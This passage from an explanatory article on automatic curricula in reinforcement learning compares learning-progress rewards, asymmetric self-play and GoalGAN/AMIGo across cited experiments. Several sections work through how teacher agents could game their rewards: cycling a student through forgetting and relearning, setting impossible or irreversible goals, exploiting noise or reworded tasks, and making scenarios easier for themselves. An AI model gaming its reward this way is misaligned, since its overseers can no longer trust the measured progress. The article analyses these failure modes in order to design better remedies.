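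So the claim that the optimal policy is unchanged is too strong for a teacher that discounts future reward. But the discrepancy does not reward forgetting, because the extra reward is larger when the student performs well. In an appendix, Lewandowski and colleagues also consider fixed-length training runs without discounting, where only final performance counts. They observe that a teacher that maximises progress in these runs also maximises final performance, as the telescoping sum implies.

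In the same appendix, the team suggests a cruder reward for cases where the scale of the scores keeps changing. The teacher gets +1 whenever performance rises and −1 whenever it falls, regardless of the amount. The team notes that this reward is no longer potential-based. A cycle of forgetting and relearning can exploit it, because keeping the sign of each change protects the reward only if the size is kept too. For example, if the arm's score drops from 0.9 to 0.5 in one step and climbs back in four steps of 0.1, the teacher loses 1 and gains 4.

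The teacher chose starting positions for students in two grid mazes and goals for a simulated robot arm, and measured performance on a fixed target task. Adding progress to the basic reward raised the area under the student's learning curve, averaged over ten runs, from 20.3 to 26.5 in one maze, Four Rooms, and from 16.5 to 34.6 on the arm. Both differences were statistically significant. So the signed reward also helped the teacher learn, because it gave feedback long before the student reached the threshold.

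### Two skills that damage each other

Signed progress cancels out only if the system counts every drop in performance. A system that tests only the task being practised, once before and once after practice, will miss drops on other tasks. If practising pushing makes the arm worse at stacking, and vice versa, the system will count the gains from relearning each task but miss the losses.

| Session | Task practised | Pushing | Stacking | Reward from the practised task | Change in the sum of both |
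|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pushing | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | Stacking | 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | Pushing | 0.5 → 0.9 | 0.9 → 0.5 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | Stacking | 0.9 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.9 | +0.4 | 0 |

The teacher earns 0.4 per session for as long as it keeps alternating, or 40 after 100 sessions. If it trained the arm to do both tasks perfectly and kept it at that level, it would earn only 0.6 in total. The reward is signed, so a measured drop in score would count against the teacher, but the stacking score always falls while the system is testing pushing. The next stacking session uses the lower score as its baseline, so the drop is never subtracted.

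Prediction gain tests only the example just used for training, so it has the same weakness that Bhaskara and Wang found in Schmidhuber's early rewards. Mean prediction gain tests a random task, so on average it would reflect any forgetting of other tasks.

Comparing each task's new score with its last recorded score removes the reward for the alternation, but it penalizes forgetting only if the teacher returns to the task. When the teacher returns to stacking, the system deducts 0.4 because the score has fallen from 0.9 to 0.5, then adds 0.4 once practice has restored it. If the teacher never assigns stacking again, it avoids the deduction, and the recorded score stays at 0.9 while the skill decays. The system therefore has to test skills on a schedule that the teacher does not control.

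### The case for absolute progress

With absolute progress, the student earns reward twice for each loss, once when it forgets the skill and again when it relearns it. But absolute progress also helps in choosing what to practice, because it sends the student back to fading skills, which a ranking by signed progress puts last.

Colas, Fournier and colleagues (2019), in *CURIOUS*, built a simulated robot arm that sets its own goals, so it acts as both teacher and student. It could reach for a point, push a cube, pick up a cube and place it, or stack two cubes. In about a tenth of its episodes the arm tested itself on a random skill. It computed progress on each skill from two equal windows of these tests. With N skills, it chose skill i with probability

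ε/N + (1 − ε)|LP_i| / Σ_j |LP_j|,

where ε is the share of random choices.

Suppose ε is 0.2, picking up has recently fallen by 0.3, stacking has risen by 0.1, and the other two skills have not changed. The arm then spends 65% of its practice on picking up and 25% on stacking. If it ignored falls, stacking would get 85% and picking up only 5%.

In one run shown in the paper, the arm forgot a skill it had mastered. After about 80,000 episodes, its success at picking up and placing the cube dropped. Absolute progress on that skill rose, and the arm practised it more.

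The team could not trigger forgetting at will, so it tested recovery with a sensor fault. After 237,500 episodes, the fault slightly shifted the perceived position of one cube, and the arm's average success over four skills dropped by about a quarter. Over ten trials, the arm regained 95% of its earlier performance after 43,000 episodes on average, while an arm that chose skills at random needed 78,000. This is good evidence that the method directs practice to where performance has dropped. It is weaker evidence for using absolute values, because the comparison was with random choice and not with signed or gains-only progress.

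*Why learning progress needs absolute values* (Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, 2024) makes a similar argument about people. In one experiment it cites, exploratory responses rose from 5% to 40% within three or four trials of a change in the task, then declined as the surprise wore off. In a cited study of mental arithmetic, absolute progress explained people's behaviour and changes in pupil size better than signed progress did. These findings concern what attracts attention and do not show what would happen if a teacher were rewarded for absolute progress.

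### Forgetting and rediscovery in Minecraft

*Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (Kanitscheider, Huizinga et al., 2021) directly compared absolute progress with gains-only progress. The student agent played Minecraft, where players dig up raw materials and craft them into tools. Each task was to obtain one of 107 items within five minutes, from easy ones such as dirt to rare ones such as diamond. An item counted as discovered once the agent obtained it in more than 5% of attempts.

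The system measured progress on each item as the difference between a faster and a slower running average of the success rate. It gave extra weight to changes at low success rates and spent 90% of practice on roughly the fifth of the items with the most progress. The agent also earned a bonus for collecting items it could not yet obtain reliably.

| How the system chose items | Bonus for collecting items | Items discovered |
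|---|---|---|
| At random | None | 17 |
| At random | For all items | 43 |
| At random | Only for items not yet reliable | About 70 |
| By gains-only progress | Only for items not yet reliable | 79 |
| By absolute progress | Only for items not yet reliable | 82 |

The gap between 79 and 82 is small, and the team plotted only one run per method because each took 21 days on 32 GPUs, though they reported that repeated runs varied little. The methods differed more clearly in stability. With gains-only progress, the agent repeatedly forgot a large share of the items and then rediscovered them.

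According to Kanitscheider and colleagues, the cycle can begin when an agent that has learned to obtain underground items gets slightly better at collecting saplings, which grow on the surface. The system then assigns saplings more often, so the agent spends more time above ground and improves at other surface items. These improvements lead to still more practice. Meanwhile the agent forgets how to obtain underground items, and the system does not respond because it ignores falling scores. After 1,000 to 2,000 training steps, the system detects some improvement underground, and the agent quickly recovers its old skills.

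With absolute progress, the system detected the fall early, assigned some underground items again and prevented the cycle. The arithmetic at the start of the section might suggest the opposite, since absolute progress gives more reward for a cycle than gains-only progress does.

CURIOUS and the Minecraft system use a fixed formula to turn recent progress into practice time, and no part of either program learns to maximise total progress. When a skill starts to fade, the formula assigns more practice, the skill recovers, and its progress score returns to zero. A teacher trained to maximise the sum of absolute progress would earn nothing once the skill was stable, and would earn more by letting it fade again.

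Bandit teachers, such as the one Graves and colleagues built, do not plan ahead, but they assign a task more often after it has yielded high reward. If such a teacher were rewarded for absolute or gains-only progress, each rewarded return to a forgotten task would make further returns more likely. The teacher might end up rotating among tasks where training on one worsens performance on the others.

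### How easily skills come and go

A teacher gains from a forgetting cycle only if skills fade and return quickly. Speckmann and Eimer (2025), in *Task Scheduling & Forgetting in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately produced such cycles in MiniGrid, a collection of grid-world puzzles. They trained an agent on a puzzle called SimpleCrossing until it solved 80% of the puzzle's tests, then on an empty grid until it solved at most 10% of those tests, and then on SimpleCrossing again.

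The agent forgot and relearned SimpleCrossing every time. In six of ten runs, it took longer to forget on each round, much as people remember material longer after repeated study. In the other four, the cycle continued at a fairly regular pace. A full cycle, from 80% to 10% and back, would yield a reward of 0.7 if only gains counted as progress and 1.4 if absolute changes did. The agent would collect this reward more and more slowly in the six runs, but the four regular runs showed no sign that it would stop.

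To earn extra reward this way, a teacher would have to find tasks that interfere with each other, like SimpleCrossing and the empty grid. When Speckmann and Eimer alternated the empty grid with a puzzle about unlocking a door, the agent also gained and lost skill at a related puzzle, in which it has to fetch a key and open a door. Practice at either door puzzle helped the other, so a teacher that alternated between those two would cause little forgetting.

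Language models can lose skills even faster. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) taught an 8-billion-parameter model to turn requests into structured plans, one family of skills at a time. After training on language and speech skills, the model produced exactly the right plan for 77% to 84% of test requests, depending on the training method. Within 6 to 10 steps of training on the next family, its success rate on the earlier skills had fallen to zero.

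The model still had much of the lost ability. One version failed all 408 requests, but when the team added the exact name of the required skill to each request, it succeeded on 69.85% of them without further training. A wrong skill name from the same family raised success to only 6.86%, and an unrelated name or random text left it at zero. The right name gives away part of the answer, since the plan has to include it, but the names alone cannot explain the recovery, because the original model, before any of this training, also scored zero when given them. Over the first 20 steps of training on the new family, success with the correct name fell to about 58% under two of the training methods and to zero under the third.

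The Minecraft agent's fast recovery also suggested to Kanitscheider and colleagues that much of its skill had remained in the network. A teacher can earn more reward per training step from a skill that returns quickly than from a new one. Suppose a student needs 1,000 steps to go from 0 to 0.9 the first time, but forgets the skill in 10 steps and recovers it in 100. A gains-only progress reward would then be about 0.0009 per step for the original learning and 0.008 per step for the cycle of forgetting and relearning, or about nine times as much. A teacher that writes its own prompts might not need to retrain the student at all, because it could leave the skill's name out of the prompt before the first test and include it before the second.

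Forgetting is also widespread. In *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025) found it in every type of deep learning they tested, including image-style classification, generative models and reinforcement learning. In one example, where a small network learned new classes in stages, forgetting rose sharply whenever the task changed, and an automatic curriculum changes tasks constantly.

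None of these systems received a reward for cycling. Speckmann and Eimer imposed the cycle by a rule, Qiu and colleagues trained on a fixed sequence, and the Minecraft system fell into its cycle through feedback between practice and measured gains. No published experiment appears to show a system learning to forget skills because relearning them earned reward. The prediction that this could happen rests on the arithmetic and on evidence that agents can lose and regain skills quickly. A test using Speckmann and Eimer's two puzzles would take little compute. Researchers could train one teacher on absolute progress and another on signed progress, let each choose between SimpleCrossing and the empty grid, and count how often the agent forgets SimpleCrossing under each.

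### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to reward the teacher only for new best scores. If the arm's best score at pushing is 0.9, a fall to 0.5 and a return to 0.9 earn nothing, while a rise to 0.95 earns 0.05. However many times the arm forgets and relearns a task, the teacher can earn at most 1 minus the starting score on that task. But the teacher also earns nothing for restoring a lost skill, so a teacher that maximises this reward has no reason to retrain one.

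Noise makes this worse, because a record never goes down. If the student's true success rate on an arm is 0.5, it may still score 0.9 in a short test. The teacher then earns 0.4 through luck, and later earns nothing when the student's true rate rises to 0.8. The limit also applies separately to each task. A teacher that invents tasks can slightly reword an old one, start a new record at zero and collect the reward again, unless the system recognises that the two tasks are the same.

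Another remedy is to test all the old skills after every change and reject any change that harms them. Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, made this the basis of an entire training method. The program searches for a pair consisting of a new task and a modified solver, and accepts it only if

- the old solver cannot do the new task;
- the modified solver can;
- the modified solver can still do every task accepted earlier.

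Under these rules a forgetting cycle cannot begin, because the program rejects any step in which the student would forget a skill. The new task may also be an old one done with less time or memory. In practice, Schmidhuber suggests requiring a minimum saving, since the program could otherwise produce a long series of tiny improvements.

This protection requires the program to retest its old skills, which Schmidhuber expects will often take much longer than checking that a new task is really new. If the program has 100 old skills and tries each one 100 times, testing each proposed change takes 10,000 attempts. To save time, he proposes tracking which parts of the solver affect which tasks, so that the program repeats only the tests that a change could affect.

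This saving influences what the program learns. *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported that, with a neural network, the program tried to invent tasks it could validate quickly because they required few changes to weights used by earlier tasks. This protects old skills, but it also disfavours tasks that require large changes to old solutions, and some valuable skills may require such changes.

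The strict rule also works better for tasks with a definite answer than for tasks measured by success rate. If each of 100 unchanged skills has a 5% chance of looking worse in a noisy test, the chance that at least one looks worse is over 99%, and the program would reject almost every improvement. Forgetting also does not always harm learning. Sanati and colleagues found that training efficiency does not always rise as forgetting falls. Schmidhuber describes a softer variant that lets the solver lose parts of old solutions as long as average performance on earlier tasks does not drop. If the teacher's reward is the change in that average over all skills, swapping pushing for stacking earns nothing, but useful trade-offs are still possible.

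A system can also save a copy of the student and start each trial lesson from that copy. The teacher then cannot lower the starting score for the next lesson by damaging the student in the current one. However, this wastes most of the training. A system that tries 20 lessons of equal length from the same copy and keeps only the best result discards 95% of its training.

The saved copy alone does not solve the problem of two competing skills. A lesson in pushing may take a student from 0.5 on pushing and 0.9 on stacking to 0.9 on pushing and 0.5 on stacking. If the system tests only pushing, it gives a reward of 0.4 and saves this student as the new starting point. A lesson in stacking can then reverse the change and earn another 0.4. To prevent this, the system has to test both skills before it replaces the saved copy.

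## Does making the teacher reach its own goals rule out impossible ones?

A teacher rewarded for the student's failures favours impossible tasks, such as lifting the bolted block. Asymmetric self-play tries to prevent this by making the teacher carry out every task before assigning it, so a teacher that cannot lift the block cannot assign that task. *Intrinsic Motivation and Automatic Curricula via Asymmetric Self-Play* (Sukhbaatar, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced the scheme and named the teacher Alice and the student Bob, as many later papers do.

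### Alice acts and Bob follows

Alice and Bob control the same body, such as one simulated robot, but each has its own policy and reward. Alice starts in a state s₀ and acts until she chooses a stop action. In the reverse version, Bob takes over where she stopped and has to return the environment to s₀. In the repeat version, the simulator first resets to s₀, and Bob has to reach the state in which Alice stopped. Bob observes his target state but not Alice's actions.

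If Alice takes t_A steps and Bob takes t_B, their rewards are

R_A = c × max(0, t_B − t_A) and R_B = −c × t_B,

where c is a constant that keeps these rewards on a similar scale to those of other tasks. The two players share a limit of t_max steps. If Bob runs out of time, the system sets t_B to t_max − t_A, which is all the time Alice left him.

The table below uses a limit of 80 steps, as in one of the team's experiments, and leaves out c. The other numbers are invented.

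| Goal | Alice's steps | Bob's steps | Alice's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Within Bob's reach, but he is slow | 10 | 25 | 15 |
| Just beyond Bob | 10 | Fails, counted as 70 | 60 |
| Slow for both | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Slow for Alice and beyond Bob | 35 | Fails, counted as 45 | 10 |

When Bob fails, Alice's reward is t_max − 2t_A, or zero if that is negative. Each step she takes lowers the reward by two, because it adds one step to her time and removes one from Bob's. Her best choice is therefore the quickest goal that Bob cannot reach. Once he learns to reach it quickly, she has to choose a goal a little further away, and this produces the curriculum.

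Alice's reward depends on Bob's current performance, not his improvement, so the system does not need to test him before and after practice. If he forgets how to reach a goal, she can earn reward by setting it again, which makes him practise it.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues also argued that in a simple world the game should teach Bob the fastest route between every pair of states. If neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, Alice must be earning nothing, because any reward would mean that Bob was taking longer than necessary and could improve. Bob must also know every fastest route, because if he were slow between two states, Alice could take the fastest route herself, set its end as the goal and earn a reward. The argument assumes a finite number of states, actions with predictable results, policies stored as complete tables, and starting states that cover the whole world.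 It also assumes either the repeat game or a world in which every change can be undone equally well.

### What the game taught Bob

The team tested the game in five environments, with ten runs for each method. In every environment except the hallway, they mixed self-play with episodes of a target task, in which Bob acted alone for an ordinary outside reward.

| Environment | Game | Target task | Result with self-play |
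|---|---|---|---|
| Hallway with 25 positions | Reverse | Go from one random position to another | Faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, about level with a bonus for rarely visited positions |
| Grid maze | Repeat | Turn on a light, open a door and reach a flag | Faster than training on the target alone |
| Mountain Car | Repeat | Drive out of a valley | About level with two specialised exploration methods; ordinary training failed |
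| Swimming worm | Reverse | Collect apples and avoid bombs | Earned reward sooner than the two exploration methods, with a similar final score to one of them |
| StarCraft | Repeat | Produce as many soldiers as possible in 200 steps | Learned faster and finished above the bonus for rarely visited states |

These comparisons count only target-task episodes, not self-play. They therefore show that Bob needed less practice on the target task, but not that he needed less practice in total.

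Alice's own learning also mattered. In the hallway, an Alice who moved at random helped Bob at first but later held him back, because he never practised long journeys. In one maze run, the trained Alice initially touched no objects, then set tasks involving one, and later two and three, while a random Alice never got beyond one.

The practice had to resemble the target task as well as be suitably difficult. In the maze's target task, the light was always off at the start and Bob had to turn it on. When the light was initially off in only 30% of self-play episodes, the reverse game worked well but the repeat game did poorly. Alice usually found the light on and could turn it off, so Bob practised turning it on in the reverse game and ending with it off in the repeat game.

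### What Alice shows by getting there

In the repeat game, Alice has already gone from s₀ to the goal with the same body that Bob will use, so at least one sequence of actions leads there under those dynamics. This rules out the bolted block, but it does not ensure that Bob can find the sequence, that it will work a second time, or that he can get back from the goal to s₀.

In the reverse game, Alice can still set Bob an impossible goal, because he has to undo what she did and some changes can't be undone. Suppose Alice knocks a block off the table in 3 of the 80 steps, and the arm cannot reach the floor. Bob then fails every time, and Alice earns 74, more than she earned in the example for a goal just beyond him. Sukhbaatar and colleagues recognised this risk, noting that if returning takes much longer than going out, Alice may do best by setting that one challenge over and over.

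The reverse game can also be too easy when actions are easier to undo than to do. In Mountain Car, coasting down the hill is much easier than climbing it, so the team used only the repeat game. Resetting the simulator removes both problems, but a physical robot cannot simply put a broken object back together.

Even in the repeat game, Alice can keep earning rewards from chance. Suppose she throws a die, which takes five steps, then stops, and Bob has to leave the die showing the same number. He has time for 15 throws, each with a one in six chance of success. Counting a complete failure as 75 steps, he takes about 28 steps on average, so Alice earns about 23 per game however much he practises. The die works like a noisy TV that Alice can switch on. The team's theoretical argument excludes this case by assuming that actions have predictable results. A simulator could also exclude it by restoring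 the state of its random number generator along with everything else, so that copying Alice's throw would give the same number.

The original reward handles time limits better. If Alice uses 45 of the 80 steps, Bob has 35 left, too few to copy her route. But she gets no reward when he fails, because 35 is less than 45. In general, Bob has enough time to copy her if she uses at most half the limit, and if she uses more, she gets no reward for his failure.

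The reward does not measure how hard a goal is to learn. An untrained Alice might stack two blocks by accident in a few steps. That goal counts as nearby under the formula, although Bob might need thousands of attempts to find the same sequence by chance. Until he does, he loses the same number of points each time he fails, so he has as little to learn from as the untrained arm.

### How Alice gets stuck

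Alice can also keep setting goals that have become too easy. Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) found this in *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* when they compared self-play with their own method, which trains an agent from starting positions increasingly far from a fixed goal. In their version of self-play, Alice walked away from the goal and Bob had to return to it. A point-like agent trained this way in a G-shaped maze learned faster than one that started from random positions, but it never learned to reach the goal from more than 40% of the starting positions.

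To show what was going wrong, the researchers replaced Bob with a simple rule. This artificial Bob could return from anywhere within a fixed radius of the goal, in a time proportional to the distance. From any farther away, he failed and received the maximum time. After ten rounds of training, Alice had learned to stop just outside that radius, always at roughly the same spot, although any other point just outside it would have earned the same reward.

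The researchers then enlarged the circle, as if Bob had suddenly improved. Suppose the radius grows from 10 to 20 metres while Alice is stopping at 11 metres. She walks at one metre per second and Bob at two. Before the change, Bob failed to get back from there and Alice earned a large reward. Now he gets back in 5.5 seconds, while she took 11 to get there, so her reward is max(0, 5.5 − 11) = 0.

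Small variations in Alice's behaviour take her to 10 or 12 metres, where she also gets no reward, so her learning algorithm has nothing to reinforce. She would have to walk more than 20 metres to find a goal with a high reward, but her policy has converged on stopping at 11. So she keeps proposing goals that Bob has already mastered.

Part of the problem was that the researchers drew Alice's movements from a bell-shaped distribution, which has a single peak and so cannot concentrate on both left and right. Sukhbaatar and colleagues had instead given Alice a list of separate actions, which let her favour several at once. But their Alice still developed a preferred direction in the swimming experiment and mostly taught Bob to swim that way. They pointed out that the reward encourages her to find the single hardest thing for Bob rather than the whole range of things he finds hard. They suggested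 training several Alices and penalising them for behaving alike.

They were less persuaded by the claim, made in a related paper, that the game was inherently unstable. That paper was on GoalGAN, a generator that aims for goals of medium difficulty. They replied that its analysis relied on a sudden jump in Bob's ability, which was unlikely in practice. The same objection applies to the artificial Bob, whose circle grew all at once, but it does not explain the maze result, where Bob learned through ordinary training and Alice still often got stuck.

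Florensa and colleagues considered making Alice's movements more random or resetting her policy. They thought either change might work in the circle but not in a realistic task, where Alice would need increasingly complex behaviour to find anything Bob could not do.

### Teaching Bob with Alice's own movements

A larger experiment at OpenAI dropped the time difference from Alice's reward and used her movements to teach Bob. Plappert, Sampedro and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Self-Play for Automatic Goal Discovery in Robotic Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to arrange objects on a table. Alice moved the objects for a fixed number of steps, and their final arrangement became the goal. Bob then started from the same initial arrangement in his own copy of the simulation. Alice could set up to five goals per episode. Once Bob failed at one, he made no more attempts in that episode,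 but Alice could keep setting goals.

Before each of Bob's turns, the program checked the goal. If Alice had moved nothing or had pushed an object off the table, the episode ended. If she had left an object outside the area that the arm could reach and the camera could see, Bob still had to try, but Alice lost 3 points.

| Alice's goal | Alice's reward if Bob fails | Alice's reward if Bob succeeds |
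|---|---|---|
| Nothing moved, or an object off the table | 0, with no attempt by Bob | 0, with no attempt by Bob |
| An object outside the permitted area | 3 | −2 |
| Valid and inside the area | 6 | 1 |

The penalty does not always remove Alice's incentive to set goals outside the permitted area. Suppose Bob never succeeds outside the area and fails at a fraction p of the goals inside it. Alice then gets a reward of 3 for a goal outside and an average of 1 + 5p for one inside, so when p is below 0.4, goals outside give her more reward on average. This incentive follows from the reward table, but the paper does not report that Alice exploited it. Ending the episode without reward, as the program did for fallen objects, is a stronger deterrent.

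Bob earned a point for each object he put in place, lost it if he moved the object away again, and earned 5 more when everything was in place. When he failed to reach a goal, the system also relabelled Alice's actions as a demonstration of how to reach it and trained him to imitate them. It skipped her demonstrations for goals he had reached himself, because she might have reached those goals by accident and inefficiently.

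Bob's training combined two objectives:

total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.5 × imitation loss.

The imitation loss falls as Bob becomes more likely to choose Alice's actions. The team capped this effect so that the loss stopped encouraging an action once it had become 20% more likely than when the system collected the data. Without the cap, imitation sometimes changed Bob's policy too abruptly and made learning unstable. To stabilise training and prevent forgetting, the team also had Alice or Bob play against an older version of the other in 20% of games.

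The team tested Bob on pushing, flipping, lifting and stacking, using one or two blocks. Bob learned all four skills without training directly on these tests. A policy that trained on the tests without a curriculum made no progress. The best hand-designed curriculum, which gradually made the goals more distant and demanding, failed to teach lifting or stacking.

The team then removed one part of the system at a time.

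| Part removed | Effect on the tests with blocks |
|---|---|
| Imitation of Alice | Bob failed every task |
| Cap on imitation | Slightly slower lifting and stacking, with some instability |
| Rule to imitate only after failures | Noticeable instability in flipping |
| Several goals per episode | Much slower and less stable learning |

The most important result is in the first row. Without imitation, Bob learned none of the tested skills, even though Alice could still set only goals that she had reached. So a possible goal can still be too hard for the student to learn by trial and error. The result also weakens the comparison with the hand-designed curricula, because students trained on those had no Alice to imitate. Some of self-play's advantage may have come from her demonstrations rather than her choice of goals.

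Imitation also let Bob learn unusual solutions from Alice. She learned to lift several blocks at once, and to build a tower and steady it with part of her arm. The team thought Bob would have had difficulty discovering such a technique alone.

Replacing the simple failure reward with the original time difference barely changed Bob's results. The comparison kept imitation and the other improvements, so the time difference may still be useful without them. Once Bob can copy Alice, it may matter less whether she chooses the shortest goal that he fails.

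A larger version used camera images and trained with up to ten objects of varied shapes. Each of its two policies ran on 256 graphics processors. The team then tested Bob on unfamiliar objects and arrangements, such as table settings, chess pieces and dominoes. Bob succeeded at many of the tasks, but had more trouble capturing rolling balls, building a rainbow from curved pieces or stacking more than three blocks. All these tests were in simulation, and Plappert and colleagues left transfer to a physical robot for later work. They also named the need to reset the environment as a limitation.

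### From the simulator to a real table

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery for Robotic Manipulation through Automatic Task Generation* (Jansonnie, Wu and colleagues, 2024) took that step with a simpler task. Alice and Bob moved a 5-centimetre cube in simulation, and a hand-written rule penalised Alice for goals outside a workspace 35 centimetres on each side. A goal also had to differ from the cube's starting position. Jansonnie and colleagues explain that a penalty for undesirable goals can stop Alice from setting tasks too complex for Bob. In their system, the penalty keeps goals inside the workspace but does not measure how hard they are to learn.

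One paper states that self-play guarantees tasks that Bob, the student, can do. But only Alice, the teacher, received the speeds of the gripper and the cube, and signals showing whether the fingers were touching the cube. Bob mainly saw positions, because speed and contact readings would differ too much on a real robot. Alice's success shows that the arm can do a task, but if two situations look the same to Bob and require different movements, he cannot reliably follow her even with an identical arm.

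Bob's policy consisted of four basic movement patterns and a controller that blended them. After self-play, the researchers froze the patterns and trained a new controller for each of six tasks. The table gives average success rates for this method and for Bob without further training.

| Task | New controller, simulation | Original Bob, simulation | New controller, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
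| Larger workspace | 83% | 94% | 83% |
| Target in the air | 100% | 94% | Not tested |
| Pushing with a closed gripper | 52% | 2% | Not tested |
| Ball instead of cube | 100% | 85% | Not tested |
| Moving the cube past a wall | 98% | 0% | 59% |
| Putting the cube in a box | 98% | 27% | Not tested |

The new controllers had practised each task and the original Bob had not, so the first two columns compare unequal amounts of training. They still show where Alice's curriculum was useful. Her games had mostly taught grasping, which helped little when the gripper stayed closed. A policy trained from scratch, which also learned from its failures by treating the positions it reached as goals, pushed the cube successfully 92% of the time.

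On the real robot, performance matched the simulation in 103 trials in the larger workspace but dropped sharply in 36 trials with the wall, which the gripper sometimes hit. Alice had shown what was possible in the simulator, where pressing on the table did no damage. On the real robot, the researchers had to keep the gripper slightly above the table because the trained policies tended to press against it.

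### When Alice makes the task easier for herself

The guarantee also needs Alice and Bob to face the same task. This is less obvious when other agents take part, as Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024) showed in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*. Their teacher controlled some simulated vehicles and tried to make vehicles driven by the student collide. It also had to demonstrate a drive without collisions while controlling every vehicle. Its reward was roughly

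student's collisions − teacher's own collisions + realism,

where realism was higher for traffic that resembled recorded driving. The difference between the two collision counts is similar to regret, the gap between the best possible result and the student's.

A teacher that controls every vehicle can coordinate them. It could make another vehicle cut sharply in front of the student but leave plenty of room when the teacher's own policy drives the student's vehicle. The teacher would then seem to have solved a scenario that it had made harder for the student.

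The researchers added two rules to prevent this. One part of the teacher controlled the threatening vehicles, and a separate part demonstrated the solution using the same kind of network as the student. The system also replayed the threatening vehicles' actions, so that the demonstrator and the student faced the same behaviour. The researchers tested the student on ordinary motorway traffic and on hand-designed dangerous situations.

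| Teacher | Collisions in ordinary traffic | Collisions in dangerous situations |
|---|---|---|
| No reward for demonstrating a solution | 1.75% | 2.14% |
| Reward for a solution, without the two rules | 0.29% | 1.3% |
| Reward for a solution, with both rules | 0.00% | 8.78% |

The students in the first two rows avoided more collisions in dangerous situations but drove worse in normal traffic. Without a reward for showing solutions, the teacher created such extreme scenarios that the student became overly cautious and swerved unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. Without the two rules, the teacher overestimated how solvable its scenarios were, with similar results. So whether the full system is better depends partly on how much ordinary driving matters.

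The teacher's reward was also a poor measure of the student's progress. While the teacher and student were both learning, the student kept improving but the reward stayed roughly flat, because each improvement made it harder for the teacher to find new failures. When the researchers stopped training the student, the teacher's reward rose as it exploited the same weaknesses.

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) also pits a teacher against a student and focuses on the difference between teaching and learning. In robotics, *SimToolReal* (2026) trains a tool-handling policy in simulation and uses it on a real robot, but picks the first goal at random within the robot's reachable workspace. Random selection creates no incentive to look for impossible goals, but it also does not adapt to what the robot can already do.

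*Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) adapts OpenAI's scheme to language models, and *GASP* (2026) describes similar systems for mathematics and programming. Alice shows that a goal is possible by reaching it, but a language model can write a question without being able to answer it, so the question alone does not show that a solution exists.

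## Does rewarding medium difficulty keep out trivial and impossible goals?

If a system records how often the student succeeds at each goal, the teacher does not need to reach the goals itself. The robot arm touches the block in 99% of its attempts and never lifts the bolted one, so a teacher rewarded only for medium success rates earns nothing for assigning either task. Like Alice's reward, this difficulty reward depends only on the student's current performance. Several systems use it to train a goal generator, a model that outputs new goals for the student.

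### GoalGAN and the band from 10% to 90%

Florensa, Held and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Goal Generation for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to any requested point. A goal is a pair of coordinates, and the robot succeeds if its centre comes close enough to that point within 500 steps. The system, GoalGAN, treats a goal g as suitable if the robot's success rate R(g) lies in a band:

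0.1 ≤ R(g) ≤ 0.9.

In each round, the generator proposes goals, and the system adds some old ones so that the robot does not forget them. The robot practises them all. The system then gives each goal a label y, which is 1 if the robot's success rate on it fell inside the band and 0 otherwise, and uses the labels to train the generator for the next round.

The generator G is one half of a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks that train against each other. The other half, the discriminator D, learns to output +1 for practised goals inside the band and −1 for practised goals outside it. It also learns to output −1 for the generator's own proposals. Its loss is

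E[y(D(g) − 1)² + (1 − y)(D(g) + 1)²] + E[(D(G(z)) + 1)²],

where z is a list of random numbers that the generator turns into a goal. The generator minimises E[D(G(z))²], so it looks for goals that leave the discriminator undecided, with an output near 0. When the generator's proposals match the suitable goals exactly, the discriminator has no way to tell the two apart.

The generator imitates the whole set of suitable goals, so it has no single best goal to settle on, unlike Alice in self-play. In a maze with several branching paths, it proposed goals along all of them at once, and a simple point-like agent could reach 98% of the maze after 100 rounds.

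An untrained robot fails at almost every random goal, so the generator would start with almost no successes to imitate. The team therefore first trained the generator on places the untrained robot had wandered into.

Over ten runs, in both open space and a U-shaped maze, the robot learned faster with GoalGAN than with random goals, asymmetric self-play or an older method based on learning progress. When the team ignored the labels and trained the generator on every goal the robot had attempted, learning slowed because the goals spread outward regardless of what the robot could do. But when the team kept the generator and labelled goals by learning progress instead of by the band, the robot learned about equally fast. In a maze where careful walking always succeeds, the two criteria pick out much the same goals.

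Only about 20% of the goals GoalGAN generated in the maze had a suitable difficulty, and that share stayed roughly constant as the robot improved. GoalGAN makes trivial and impossible goals less common than random choice does, but the robot still spends much of its practice on them.

### AMIGo and the rising threshold

Campero, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2020), in *Learning with AMIGO*, measured difficulty by time. Their student solves MiniGrid puzzles with keys, doors and chests, in rooms whose layout changes every episode. The teacher points to a tile, and the student has to change what is on it, for example by stepping there, opening a door or removing an object. The teacher receives

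- +0.7 if the student reaches the goal in t* steps or more;
- −0.3 if the student reaches it sooner or never reaches it.

If the student succeeds slowly in a fraction q of its attempts, the teacher's average reward is 0.7q − 0.3(1 − q) = q − 0.3. Both the bolted block and a tile next to the student give −0.3. The reward is highest at q = 1, when the student reaches the goal slowly on every attempt. GoalGAN would reject that goal as mastered.

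The student earns less the longer it takes, so it learns to reach goals faster, and goals that once took many steps gradually take fewer. The threshold t* also rises by one step whenever the student reaches ten goals in a row in more than t* steps each. Under these rules as the paper states them, a goal that takes exactly t* steps earns the teacher its reward but does not count towards raising the threshold. A teacher that always found such goals could keep the difficulty constant and earn 0.7 each time. Campero and colleagues do not report this happening, and it would be hard to do because the layouts change.

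The table compares AMIGo with the best of four methods that give the student a bonus for exploring. Scores are averages over five runs, and a score near 1 means the student solves the whole puzzle quickly. The last two columns show how many million steps AMIGo needed to reach its final score, first with the teacher's full reward and then with one part of it removed.

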